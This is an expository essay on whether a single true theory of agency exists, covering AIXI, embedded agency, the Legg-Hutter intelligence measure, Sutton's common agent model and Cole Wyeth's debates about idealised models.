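# Is there one true theory of agency, and when can idealised models of agents be relied on?

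## Ideal agents and the question of one theory

An agent is a system that steers outcomes by choosing actions based on what it observes. People, firms and chess programs all fit this definition. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have built mathematical accounts of agents, and many of these accounts describe an ideal agent, such as one that never miscalculates or has unlimited time to think. No real agent is like that, but researchers use the ideals partly because they can prove theorems about them. Some also use them to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

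This practice raises the questions of whether one theory could be true of agents in every context, and when a model that everyone knows to be false can still support a conclusion about a real system.

In the usual set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number scoring how well things just went. The history is the record of everything so far. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy as a function from the history to the next action, that is, a rule that gives the next action for any history. A policy also covers histories that never occur, so it contains much more than the sequence of actions the agent actually takes.

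### Choosing by expected utility

Suppose a traveller can drive to the station by the motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.7 and 60 minutes with probability 0.3. The back road always takes 35 minutes. If she cares only about time, she can give each outcome a value, its utility, equal to minus the number of minutes. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the motorway that is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−60) = −32, and for the back road it is −35, so she should take the motorway.

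Now suppose her train leaves in 40 minutes, and let the utility be 1 if she catches it and 0 if she misses it. The expected utility is 0.7 for the motorway and 1 for the back road, so the back road is now the better choice, even though the roads and the odds haven't changed.

An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The rule takes probabilities and utilities as inputs but does not specify where they come from. For an agent in an unfamiliar world, working out the probabilities is a large part of the problem.

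### The AIXI equation

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an expected utility maximiser with the probabilities filled in. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two existing pieces. Sequential decision theory settles what to do when the agent knows the true probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities when it doesn't. The utility is total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave a one-line formula for AIXI's action in cycle $k$, which in slightly condensed notation is

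$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action in cycle $t$, $r_t$ is the reward, and $x_t$ is the observation and reward together. The agent's last cycle is $m$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ marks a sequence from the first cycle to the last. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program; $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

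Each program $q$ in AIXI's sum is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given AIXI's actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. The sum includes every program whose output matches AIXI's actual past followed by one imagined future. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that would have output a different past.

**The weight.** Each remaining program $q$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program gets a little less than one in a million. This weight is the chance of spelling out $q$ if each bit of $U$'s input is chosen by tossing a fair coin. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses that favours those with short programs. Solomonoff's version covers only sequence prediction. AIXI's inner sum extends it to sequences that depend on the agent's actions, as Hutter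 explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

The square bracket and the operators to its left describe how AIXI plans. The bracket adds up the reward in an imagined future. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ picks AIXI's best action. They alternate in time order because a later action can depend on what AIXI will have seen by then.

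A toy case shows why the alternation matters. Suppose only two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 12, are still consistent with AIXI's experience. Their weights are in a ratio of four to one, so we can rescale them to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without changing which action is best. A left button gives a reward of 1 under either program. A right button gives 0 if the shorter program is true and 4 if the longer one is. With one cycle to go, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so AIXI presses left. With two cycles to go, the best plan that starts with left is worth 2. Pressing right first reveals which program is true. With probability 0.2, AIXI gets 4 and presses right again, for a total of 8. With probability 0.8, it gets nothing and then presses left, for a total of 1. The average is 2.4, so AIXI tries the right button first, without needing a separate rule telling it to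 explore.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains that AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the Solomonoff prior. In a particular environment, AIXI can easily do worse than another agent. In the toy case, an agent that only ever presses left would collect 2 if the shorter program were true, while AIXI would collect 1.

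Hutter calls AIXI a "sound and complete" theory of an optimal rational agent. By this he means that the theory is free of internal contradiction and that its definition leaves no gaps, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the choice of prior open. The claim of completeness is slightly too strong, because someone still has to choose the universal machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. Changing the machine adds only a constant to program lengths, but Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice may matter in practice. Even if AIXI were fully sound and complete, it wouldn't follow that other agents behave like it or that they ought to try.

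### What AIXI assumes away

The most obvious idealisation is unlimited computation. The inner sum includes infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce the required output. Hutter named this early on as the model's major drawback. He also describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses at the next action that eventually settles on the right one, though in general nobody could tell when it had settled. Every physical agent is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computation. Researchers have built bounded approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one of them, which samples possible futures instead of searching them all, learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules. It still falls far short of the ideal, and Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force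 versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each steady gain.

The other large idealisation, which is easier to miss, is that the agent in the equation sits outside the environment. Actions go into $q$, observations and rewards come out, and nothing that $q$ does can alter how AIXI computes its choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to a man, Alexei, playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, he can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent. She is part of the world she acts on, and it can read, copy or change her. She is also smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full hypothesis about it.

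For Emmy, even the meaning of "choose the best action" is unclear. Suppose she can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and she understands herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five. She might try to work out what the ten would bring by conditioning on taking it, as Bayesians do. But she gives that event probability zero, so she would have to divide zero by zero.

AIXI has a version of this problem by definition. Every hypothesis in its sum is a computable program, but AIXI is incomputable, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI that it interacts with. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to state and prove mathematically the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of embedded agents. Genewein and colleagues describe one recent attempt at repair, an extension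 in which the agent's hypotheses can include other universal agents. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as both a foil and a benchmark. They feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

### Three jobs for a theory

A model like AIXI is one part of a theory of agency, which is a general account of how agents behave, how they should behave, or how to build them. These are separate questions. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, begins his essay sequence *Meta-theory of rationality* by asking when a theory is useful for building agents, for describing them, or for becoming a better agent, and how closely the answers should be connected.

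A theory can fail as a description of an agent and still work as advice or as a design for a machine. If the traveller with a train to catch takes the motorway when another route has higher expected utility, she falsifies expected utility theory as a description of her, assuming the utilities were right. Her choice doesn't count against the theory as advice, and we would say that she made a mistake. Neither judgement affects whether a programmer could use the theory to build a working route planner.

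In *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth compares AIXI with the Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action, so the agent can ignore the rest of the past. He considers this framework much more limited and much less elegant than AIXI, but thinks it has probably been far more useful for building agents. Video games satisfy its assumption exactly, and the assumption makes practical algorithms possible.

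AIXI describes no physical agent exactly, nobody can follow it exactly as advice, and nobody can run it. Its defenders therefore have to claim something weaker, such as that very capable agents resemble it in some important respect.

### What a universal theory would have to be

A universal theory is a single theory of agency that is true and informative in every context. It would have to cover agents whether they have plenty of computation or very little, act alone or reason about each other, and are outside their world or inside it. It would also have to be finite enough to write down, or nobody could possess it.

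Each condition excludes a theory that meets the others. "Every agent does whatever its policy dictates" is finite and true everywhere, but uninformative. Expected utility theory can become equally uninformative if the theorist may pick the utility function after seeing the behaviour. Giving utility 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it does, and 0 to every other history, makes any policy a maximiser of expected utility. A catalogue of every possible agent's behaviour in every situation would be true and informative, but infinite. AIXI is informative and can be defined in one line, but it is not true of real agents, which are bounded and embedded.

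What it means for a theory of agency to be true depends on what the theory is for. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field's methods, contrasts scientific theories, which have to match observations, with mathematical ones, which have to follow from their axioms whether or not the axioms reflect anything real. A descriptive theory of agency has to meet the first standard. A theory that gives advice relies more on the second, and the dispute is then about whether an agent should accept its axioms. Some researchers would drop the search for a true theory. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats talk of an agent's memory or its model of other minds as a way of compressing its behaviour, which people choose because it predicts well in a particular setting. If that is right, different settings may call for different descriptions.

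### Wyeth's position

In his essay *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth writes that he is "not sure" that a true theory of agency applicable to all contexts exists, because agents keep figuring things out and whatever they figure out may then belong in the theory. In the discussion under a later post, *We are confused about agency*, he says he thinks expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents. He does not expect a very clean theory for bounded agents, and he is unsure whether any finite set of concepts is enough to understand agency.

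He still uses idealised models wherever he expects them to be reliable enough to support conclusions about real systems. His aim is to model superintelligent agents abstractly and draw conclusions about their safety, and he already uses different models for different situations. He considers AIXI, which is uncertain about the world but has no limits on computation, a roughly appropriate model of an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. For agents of similar intelligence reasoning about one another, he prefers a model that uses reflective oracles, which are randomised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

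Wyeth contrasts this approach with that of researchers who want a theory they can eventually run as code, among whom he counts Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. The difference affects how much a false assumption matters. A proof that a particular program is safe requires the theorem's assumptions to hold for that program, whereas someone looking for a flaw in a proposed safety plan can accept many false assumptions, provided that the flaw doesn't depend on them. Wyeth says he is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why plans will fail, but he sets a higher standard for concluding that one will work.

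The sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, by the same person, proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for the whole field. One can propose this without believing that AIXI is the true theory of agents, because a paradigm in this sense is a shared set of tools. Part of his programme is to use those tools to state exactly where AIXI goes wrong.

Settling whether there is one true theory of agency would not settle whether an idealised model can be relied on. A physicist can use a formula that ignores air resistance to predict a pendulum's swing well if the air is thin and the swing is small, whether or not physics has a final theory. Similarly, whether a conclusion drawn from AIXI holds for a real system depends on whether that system has close enough versions of the features that produce the conclusion. It might have them even if there is no universal theory of agency, and the existence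 of such a theory would not guarantee the conclusion, because AIXI might differ from the theory in exactly the feature the conclusion needs.

A person can therefore consistently hold any of the four combinations. Wyeth leans towards thinking that there is no universal theory but that some idealised models are reliable. Someone else could expect a universal theory of embedded agents and distrust every conclusion drawn from AIXI in the meantime, or could accept both the theory and the models, treating AIXI as the theory's limiting case. Rejecting both is the bleakest combination, because it would leave only the study of particular systems one at a time.

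A universal theory of agency would still be a great help to anyone who relies on idealised models, because they could use it to calculate how far a given model goes wrong in a given case. Without one, they need other evidence that a model is reliable.

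## Reasons to expect one theory of agency

Physicists can write down exact equations for momentum and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, yet no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Fitness depends on the organism's genes, body and behaviour, and on where it lives.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo used this contrast to describe a disagreement about theories of agency when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, he meant the view that intelligence and reasoning are more like momentum than like fitness. A realist in this sense expects to find a simple and powerful framework that describes intelligence in general, and an ideal decision theory. She also expects a given body of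 evidence to determine how confident an agent should be, even when the agent has little time to think. Ngo didn't count AIXI as such a framework because it works by brute force. He compared offering AIXI as a theory of intelligence to offering physics as a theory of biology.

### Ngo's doubts and his change of mind

In 2018 Ngo was sceptical of realism about agency because human and animal intelligence looked messy to him, as did neural networks, the closest copy anyone had built. He suspected that a much smarter mind could still be an odd assembly of parts, so that describing it as having "beliefs" would leave out a great deal. He saw some evidence for realism. People cope with many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that some general principle explains this ability. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to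 formalise.

Some critics objected to the example of fitness, saying that it has an exact definition, the expected number of descendants, and that population geneticists build mathematical theories on it. Others disputed the inference that because brains are messy, a theory of intelligence must be too. The general theory of planets is much simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a general theory of intelligence might likewise be much simpler than a description of a brain.

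That is a good answer if the mess comes from the accidents of biology, but less so if it comes from the problem that brains solve. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each is a cleanly defined problem, but its better algorithms are harder to describe. The method that students learn takes about n³ steps and fits on a few lines. Mathematicians have found more complicated methods that take about n^2.8 steps, and far more complicated ones that take about n^2.4. If thinking well with limited computation is like this, a better agent might be harder to describe than a worse one.

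By 2020 Ngo preferred to describe the disagreement as one over how much people expected to learn about the AI systems they worried about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. On this view, someone can accept a beautiful theory of the limit and still doubt that it is very relevant to any real system.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had a doubt of this second kind, and *Something like realism about rationality* breaks it into steps. Engineers can build many levels on top of a precise theory, so a programmer can rely on a chip without thinking about electrons. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more levels above it. Real AI systems are at least that far above any mathematical theory of embedded agents, and such theories will always be imprecise. The wiki page tentatively suggests that Abram Demski would reject the last step. Demski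 thinks that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help people roughly predict how systems built by other methods behave.

Ngo has since changed his position "dramatically", as he puts it, and now endorses a view very close to the realism he once doubted. He thinks researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also believes that the principles of agency are scale-free, meaning they hold for agents of every size. If so, evidence about firms and states could improve technical work on AI, and vice versa.

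This would be a strong form of universal theory, but nobody seems to have the mathematics for it yet. *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay that calls for such a formalism, says it must treat an agent made of smaller agents as the same type of object as its parts. A model in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

Some regularities may well hold at many scales. A company can make ten-year investments if nothing could bankrupt it within ten years, and ants that survive or die together as a colony mostly cooperate. A critic of scale-free theories accepts rules like these but doubts that they are enough. They don't explain how millions of people work together to build a country that starts a space programme, and we may most want to predict the exceptions to them.

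### The same parts in many fields

A realist can also cite Richard Sutton's argument, in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), that psychology, economics, control theory, neuroscience and AI have converged on one picture of an agent. Sutton is a leading figure in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward.

Different vocabularies hide much of the agreement. Psychologists describe an organism that receives stimuli from its environment and sends responses. Control theorists describe a controller that receives the state of a "plant", such as a boiler, and sends it control signals. Sutton translates both into the usual set-up of agent, world, actions, observations and reward. Other fields call the reward "payoff", "gain", "utility" or (with the sign reversed) "cost". Sutton puts four components inside the agent.

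| Component | What it does | Some of its forms in different fields |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Condenses past observations and actions into a summary, the "subjective state" | State estimation in control theory; recurrent network activity in deep learning |
| Reactive policy | Maps the subjective state quickly to an action | Stimulus–response associations in psychology |
| Value function | Estimates the total reward that will follow from a state | Cost-to-go in operations research; utility functions in economics |
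| Transition model | Predicts the next state for each possible action | Cognitive maps in psychology; game-tree search in AI |

When the agent plans, it uses the transition model to simulate an action and the value function to judge the result. It then adjusts its reactive policy to favour actions that turn out well in simulation, without having to take any of them.

If fields with different subjects and methods arrive at the same parts, the parts probably belong to agency itself and not to the habits of one discipline. This argument is stronger the more independently the fields arrived at them, and Sutton's own history shows a good deal of borrowing. The modern use of "reward" seems to come from work on Markov decision processes in the 1960s. Reinforcement learning took value functions from dynamic programming, a method for solving decision problems backwards from their end. Neuroscientists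 then used the idea in an influential theory that bursts of dopamine are errors in a value function, so these three fields didn't discover it independently. The case for independent support is stronger for the transition model, because Edward Tolman's 1948 argument that rats form a map of their surroundings came from experiments on rats, not from engineering.

Sutton's selection rule also makes agreement easier to find. He includes what the fields have in common and leaves out what only some of them accept. He even leaves out his own idea that agents set themselves auxiliary tasks, because too few researchers share it. The model doesn't cover exploration or curiosity, and it describes learning only in the reactive policy, in general terms. He also excludes anything specific to our world, including language and other agents. These exclusions are sensible for a common vocabulary, but a universal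 theory of agency would have to cover agents that reason about one another.

The model that remains describes the parts of an agent more than it explains how agents behave. Two agents can have all four components and behave completely differently, depending on what the components compute. Sutton offers the model as a starting point, so that researchers can explain a new design by how it differs from a standard one.

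The anatomy is still some evidence for a common theory, because most of it would be useless to an agent with unlimited computation. AIXI does not need a summary of the past, because it goes back to the whole history at every step, and it does not need to store quick judgements of value, because it can work everything out afresh. Sutton's agent needs both because it has limited time to compute before it acts. So the convergence, as far as it is real, is evidence that bounded agents share principles, and they are the kind of agent for which a universal theory looks least likely.

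Cole Wyeth accepts much of this. In *We are confused about agency*, he says that statistics, economics, game theory, AI and other fields already share powerful concepts, such as probability. In the comments, he adds that one person could combine them into a picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. But he also compares agency with life. Living things share DNA, a history of natural selection and thermodynamic limits, yet they use a huge variety of mechanisms. We would therefore expect to find shared concepts even if agency were as varied as life.

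### One measure for every agent

Universal theories have to apply to agents that have almost nothing in common, such as a rat and a chess program. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, showed that at least a definition can do so. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and extracted a common core: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part of that sentence into mathematics. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

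$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in it. The set $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. With this cap, Legg and Hutter don't have to choose how much to discount later rewards. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weights therefore favour simple environments, as the Solomonoff prior does.

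Suppose one environment has a complexity of 5 bits and another 15 bits. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. An agent that earns only 0.1 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.003, roughly a hundred times as much.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. One that acts at random scores very low because it exploits no pattern. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, then takes the best-looking action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

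A learner that remembers its last two actions does better still, because it can succeed in environments that reward alternating between "up" and "down". Looking two steps ahead helps further. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from its occasional random moves.

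AIXI gets the highest score that any agent can have. This doesn't independently confirm that AIXI is the right ideal, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. They were much less sure how humans would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses, and they wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well.

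The weights are the most disputable part. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They want to reward agents for this reasoning even when it turns out badly. In one of their examples, a stranger points to banknotes in turn and hands over each one if you say "yes", until the thirteenth "yes", when he shoots you. They still consider "yes" the intelligent answer in that round. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their definition a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the weights are one choice among many. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice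 of reference machine.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare their definition with that of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing some fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests will fall short of it.

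This is a fair defence of a definition, but a theory of agency has to do more. Intelligence as defined by $\Upsilon$ is rather like fitness. "Expected number of descendants" is also an exact definition that applies to every organism, but, as Ngo pointed out in 2018, it is difficult to work out that number from an organism's traits. Similarly, $\Upsilon$ is an expected reward, and the formula gives no general way to work out an agent's score from its design. Legg and Hutter do this for very simple agents, by informal argument, and say that it is usually difficult for more complex ones.

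They also keep limits on computation out of the definition, calling their inclusion "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but it leaves open how an agent with limited resources should use them. Some program of at most a million bits must have the highest $\Upsilon$, because there are only finitely many such programs, but it could be as hard to understand as the best methods for multiplying tables of numbers.

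### Flaws as clues

Expected utility theory works well for ideal agents. Coherence theorems add to its appeal by showing that agents who break certain rules of consistent choice do worse by their own standards. But the theory works less well for bounded and embedded agents. In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, one commenter argues that these failures are a reason for optimism, because they suggest that a much better paradigm is waiting to be found, and that researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues to it. Before Einstein, physicists had many accurate equations involving space and time but were still deeply confused about both.

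Wyeth replied that physics is a special case, and that he sees no prior reason to expect a theory of bounded agents to be as elegant. He thinks most scientific progress outside physics doesn't consist of one elegant theory overthrowing another.

A commenter answered that new theories often contain old ones as limiting cases, and not only in physics. For example, Newton's formula for momentum is mass times velocity, and Einstein's divides this by a factor that depends on the object's speed relative to that of light. Newton's formula is the low-speed limit of Einstein's, and at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion. By analogy, a comprehensive theory of agents with a computational bound $b$ should turn into a theory of unbounded agents as $b$ grows without limit, and is probably wrong if it doesn't.

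Wyeth replied that this shows only what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like, not that one exists.

He is right about the logic, and the Legg–Hutter measure, $\Upsilon$, helps explain why the condition is so weak. As the permitted program length grows, the best program's score on $\Upsilon$ gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's, because a long enough program can store AIXI's choices for as many cycles as matter. The best programs therefore have a tidy limit, as the commenter requires, but the best program at each length could still be a jumble with no useful theory behind it. The limit also doesn't single out one theory, since many different ways of saving computation approach the same ideal when computation is plentiful.

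The commenter said that the limit argument was meant to show that this pattern isn't peculiar to physics, not to prove anything, and that the real disagreement was about what to expect before seeing the evidence. Wyeth's reply doesn't settle that disagreement. If flawed theories have usually given way to better and more general ones, that is some reason to expect it to happen again. How strong a reason depends on whether agency is more like planetary motion, where the people who insisted on a simple mathematical rule were eventually proved right, or more like start-up success, where people have learned more from trial and error than from elegant equations.

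Wyeth's comparison with biology gives some support to each side. A commenter pointed out that a biologist in 1900 could know about evolution and still lack fundamental concepts, such as the networks through which genes switch one another on and off, and might well have underestimated how much was missing. The commenter also denied that irreducible detail rules out deep understanding. A laptop's operating system needs complicated code for its keyboard, screen and memory, but its underlying principles make it far easier to understand than a heap of machine code. This is a good reason to keep looking for principles even though agents are complicated, but it is weaker evidence that those principles exist. Programmers organise an operating system so that other programmers can work on it, and neither evolution nor the training of a neural network serves that purpose.

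The two sides also disagree about how much depends on the answer. Wyeth regards AI safety as an engineering problem, closer to landing a person on the moon than to inventing relativity, and doubts that solving it requires a complete theory of agency. His opponent in the thread used the same comparison to place AI safety research at about the stage of the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. On that estimate, most of the scientific work remains to be done.

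A theory that correctly predicts how agents behave under a particular limit on computation, and that becomes expected utility theory as the limit rises, would strengthen the case for one theory of agency. Nobody in the thread offered one. Wyeth bases his case against expecting one on what he calls "a bundle of intuitions and models from theoretical computer science", and he gives a probability of only about 65 per cent to his claim that "confused" is the wrong word for the current state of knowledge about agency.

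## The argument that agents absorb whatever they discover

One of Wyeth's reasons for doubting that a universal theory of agency exists is that agents invent theory, "so agent theory keeps pulling more stuff into itself", as he writes in the comments on *We are confused about agency*. For example, an insurer with a table of death rates by age sets different premiums from one who relies on hunches. To predict the first insurer's prices, you need to know about the table, which somebody had to invent.

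He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises.

1. Agents invent theory.
2. What they invent changes how they act.
3. A theory of agency that is true and informative in every context has to account for how agents act, so it has to take in whatever they invent.
4. There is no last invention.

It would follow that nobody can ever finish the theory. We can call this the absorption argument.

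The first two premises are hard to deny, and they hold even when the invention is itself a theory of agency. In *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI system discovered and adopted a more sophisticated decision theory as it became smarter than people. The fourth premise is also plausible, if only because there are always more theorems to prove. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Wyeth qualifies with the words "at least potentially" in *Modeling versus Implementation*.

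His example comes from statistics. If Bayesian updating belongs to the theory, he asks, why stop at defining it and not go on to develop the theory of exponential families? These are families of probability distributions for which a fixed number of summary figures is enough to estimate the distribution's parameters, however much data comes in. In the simplest case, an agent estimating a biased coin's chance of heads after a million tosses needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, and can forget their order. Knowing this lets an agent with a small memory do things it otherwise couldn't, so the result is part of how it updates.

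AIXI would gain nothing from the theorem, because it never needs to summarise its past. The absorption argument therefore applies mainly to bounded agents, which still have methods to work out.

### A guesser that finds a pattern

Suppose an agent has to guess each bit of a sequence before seeing it. It guesses whichever of 0 and 1 has come up more often, and guesses 0 when they are tied. The sequence is 010101 and so on. Before each 0 the counts are tied, so the agent guesses 0 and is right. Before each 1 there has been one extra 0, so it guesses 0 again and is wrong. It scores 50 per cent as long as it keeps this method. Then it discovers that the bits alternate, and from then on it guesses every bit correctly.

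One theorist describes the agent by listing the concepts it uses. His list contained only "frequency", and he now has to add "alternation". If the sequence changes to 00110011, he may have to add something else. Another theorist says only that the agent uses the best hypothesis it can find. She has nothing to add, but her theory fitted a score of 50 per cent as well as it fits 100 per cent. She can predict very little until she knows what the agent can find.

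A better theory would describe how the agent looks for patterns. Suppose that after every hundred bits it checks whether repeating some block would reproduce everything so far, trying blocks up to half the length of its history. If any block works, it uses the shortest. Anyone who knows this rule can predict a score of 50 per cent on the first hundred bits of 010101 and 100 per cent afterwards, and the same for 00110011. They can also predict that the agent will fail on 01001000100001, where each run of 0s is one longer than the last. A child might spot this pattern, but no repeating block ever fits it, so the agent will go on guessing 0 and miss every 1.

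The rule takes three sentences and never mentions alternation, yet no finite list contains all the patterns that the agent might come to use. The conclusion of the absorption argument can therefore be read in two ways. On the weak reading, the content of agency is open-ended, and nobody can list everything that agents will discover and do as a result. On the strong reading, there is no finite core theory, meaning an informative part of a theory of agency that would stay fixed whatever particular agents discovered. Requiring the core to be informative rules out claims like "every agent follows its policy". Only the weak reading is true of the guesser.

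The guesser is an easy case because it always searches the same way. If it started testing formulas as well as blocks, the three-sentence rule would become outdated, just as the list did. A theorist could then try to describe how the agent changes its methods. If the agent is a computer program, such a description always exists, because the original program and the agent's observations together determine every later change. But that program might be enormous and have nothing in common with another agent's. The strong reading needs both the premise that agents keep inventing and the further claim that agents which improve their own methods of discovery have no informative principles in common.

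### Building in only the means of discovery

Many AI researchers would leave discoveries out of the theory and include only the means of making them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives this advice to people who build AI systems, based on the field's history. Most computer chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps at first but later holds a system back, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

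Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. In effect, he accepts the weak reading and rejects the strong one.

His history is good evidence that a few general methods can produce a great deal of particular knowledge, but weaker evidence for a sharp line between methods and discoveries. He says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image, which works because a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. People discovered this about images and built it into the networks. Learning by self-play was a discovery too. An agent that improved its own methods would make more discoveries of this kind, and any of them might replace part of its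 original method. "Search and learning" would probably still describe what the agent did, but so generally that it would mean little more than "it uses the best hypothesis it can find".

Part of Wyeth's motivation for *Meta-theory of rationality* is the same question of which concepts belong in the core design of an AI system and which the system should discover for itself. He suspects that researchers usually assume, without saying so, that the core is whatever you need to build an agent that repeatedly improves itself. He finds this unsatisfying because the progress of machine learning suggests to him that people could build such an agent with very little theory.

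We could instead ask for a self-improving agent whose design has a theoretical justification. Wyeth thinks researchers already have reasonably good concepts for this, and one of them is Levin search, a method for problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, until one produces an answer that passes the check. Any method discovered later is already among the programs, so the search never has to add it. The search is slower than that method only by a constant factor, which depends on the length of the method's program.

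But the factor can be huge. If the clever method is a program that takes one second to run, Levin search needs about 17 minutes when the program is 10 bits long and about 36 million years when it is 50 bits long. Wyeth remarks that self-improving systems derived from theory tend to be impractical compared with rougher machine learning methods. So an agent with enough time can have a fixed core, but an agent that has to be fast needs a stock of discoveries, and we can't predict from the theory of Levin search which ones it will have.

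### What a self-improving agent would keep

In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth asks what characterizes the core theory. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI alignment, answers that its elements would tend to be things that an individual mind converges on over time, that determine the mind's ultimate effects, and that survive when the mind reflects on and modifies itself. He adds that if minds tend to modify something away, it is probably not core.

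These marks suit agents that improve their own methods of discovery, and they exclude a lot. The guesser will drop alternation as soon as the sequence changes, but the habit of trying simple patterns first might last through many changes of method. Benson-Tilsen also expects some values to last. He thinks he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and would never reverse it, however much he changed himself, unless someone else tampered with his mind.

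Convergence has some mathematical support. Wyeth points out that Bayesians who start from different probabilities tend to come to agree quickly. Suppose two people study a coin. One starts as if she had already seen nine heads and one tail, and the other as if he had seen one head and nine tails, so they put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.1. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, their estimates are 0.702 and 0.694.

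But this works only because each takes seriously the possibilities the other does. Someone who predicts bits from their frequency and someone who knows that the bits alternate can watch the same sequence forever without coming to agree, because the first hasn't thought of the right hypothesis. Agreement about known hypotheses doesn't show that agents will invent the same new ones.

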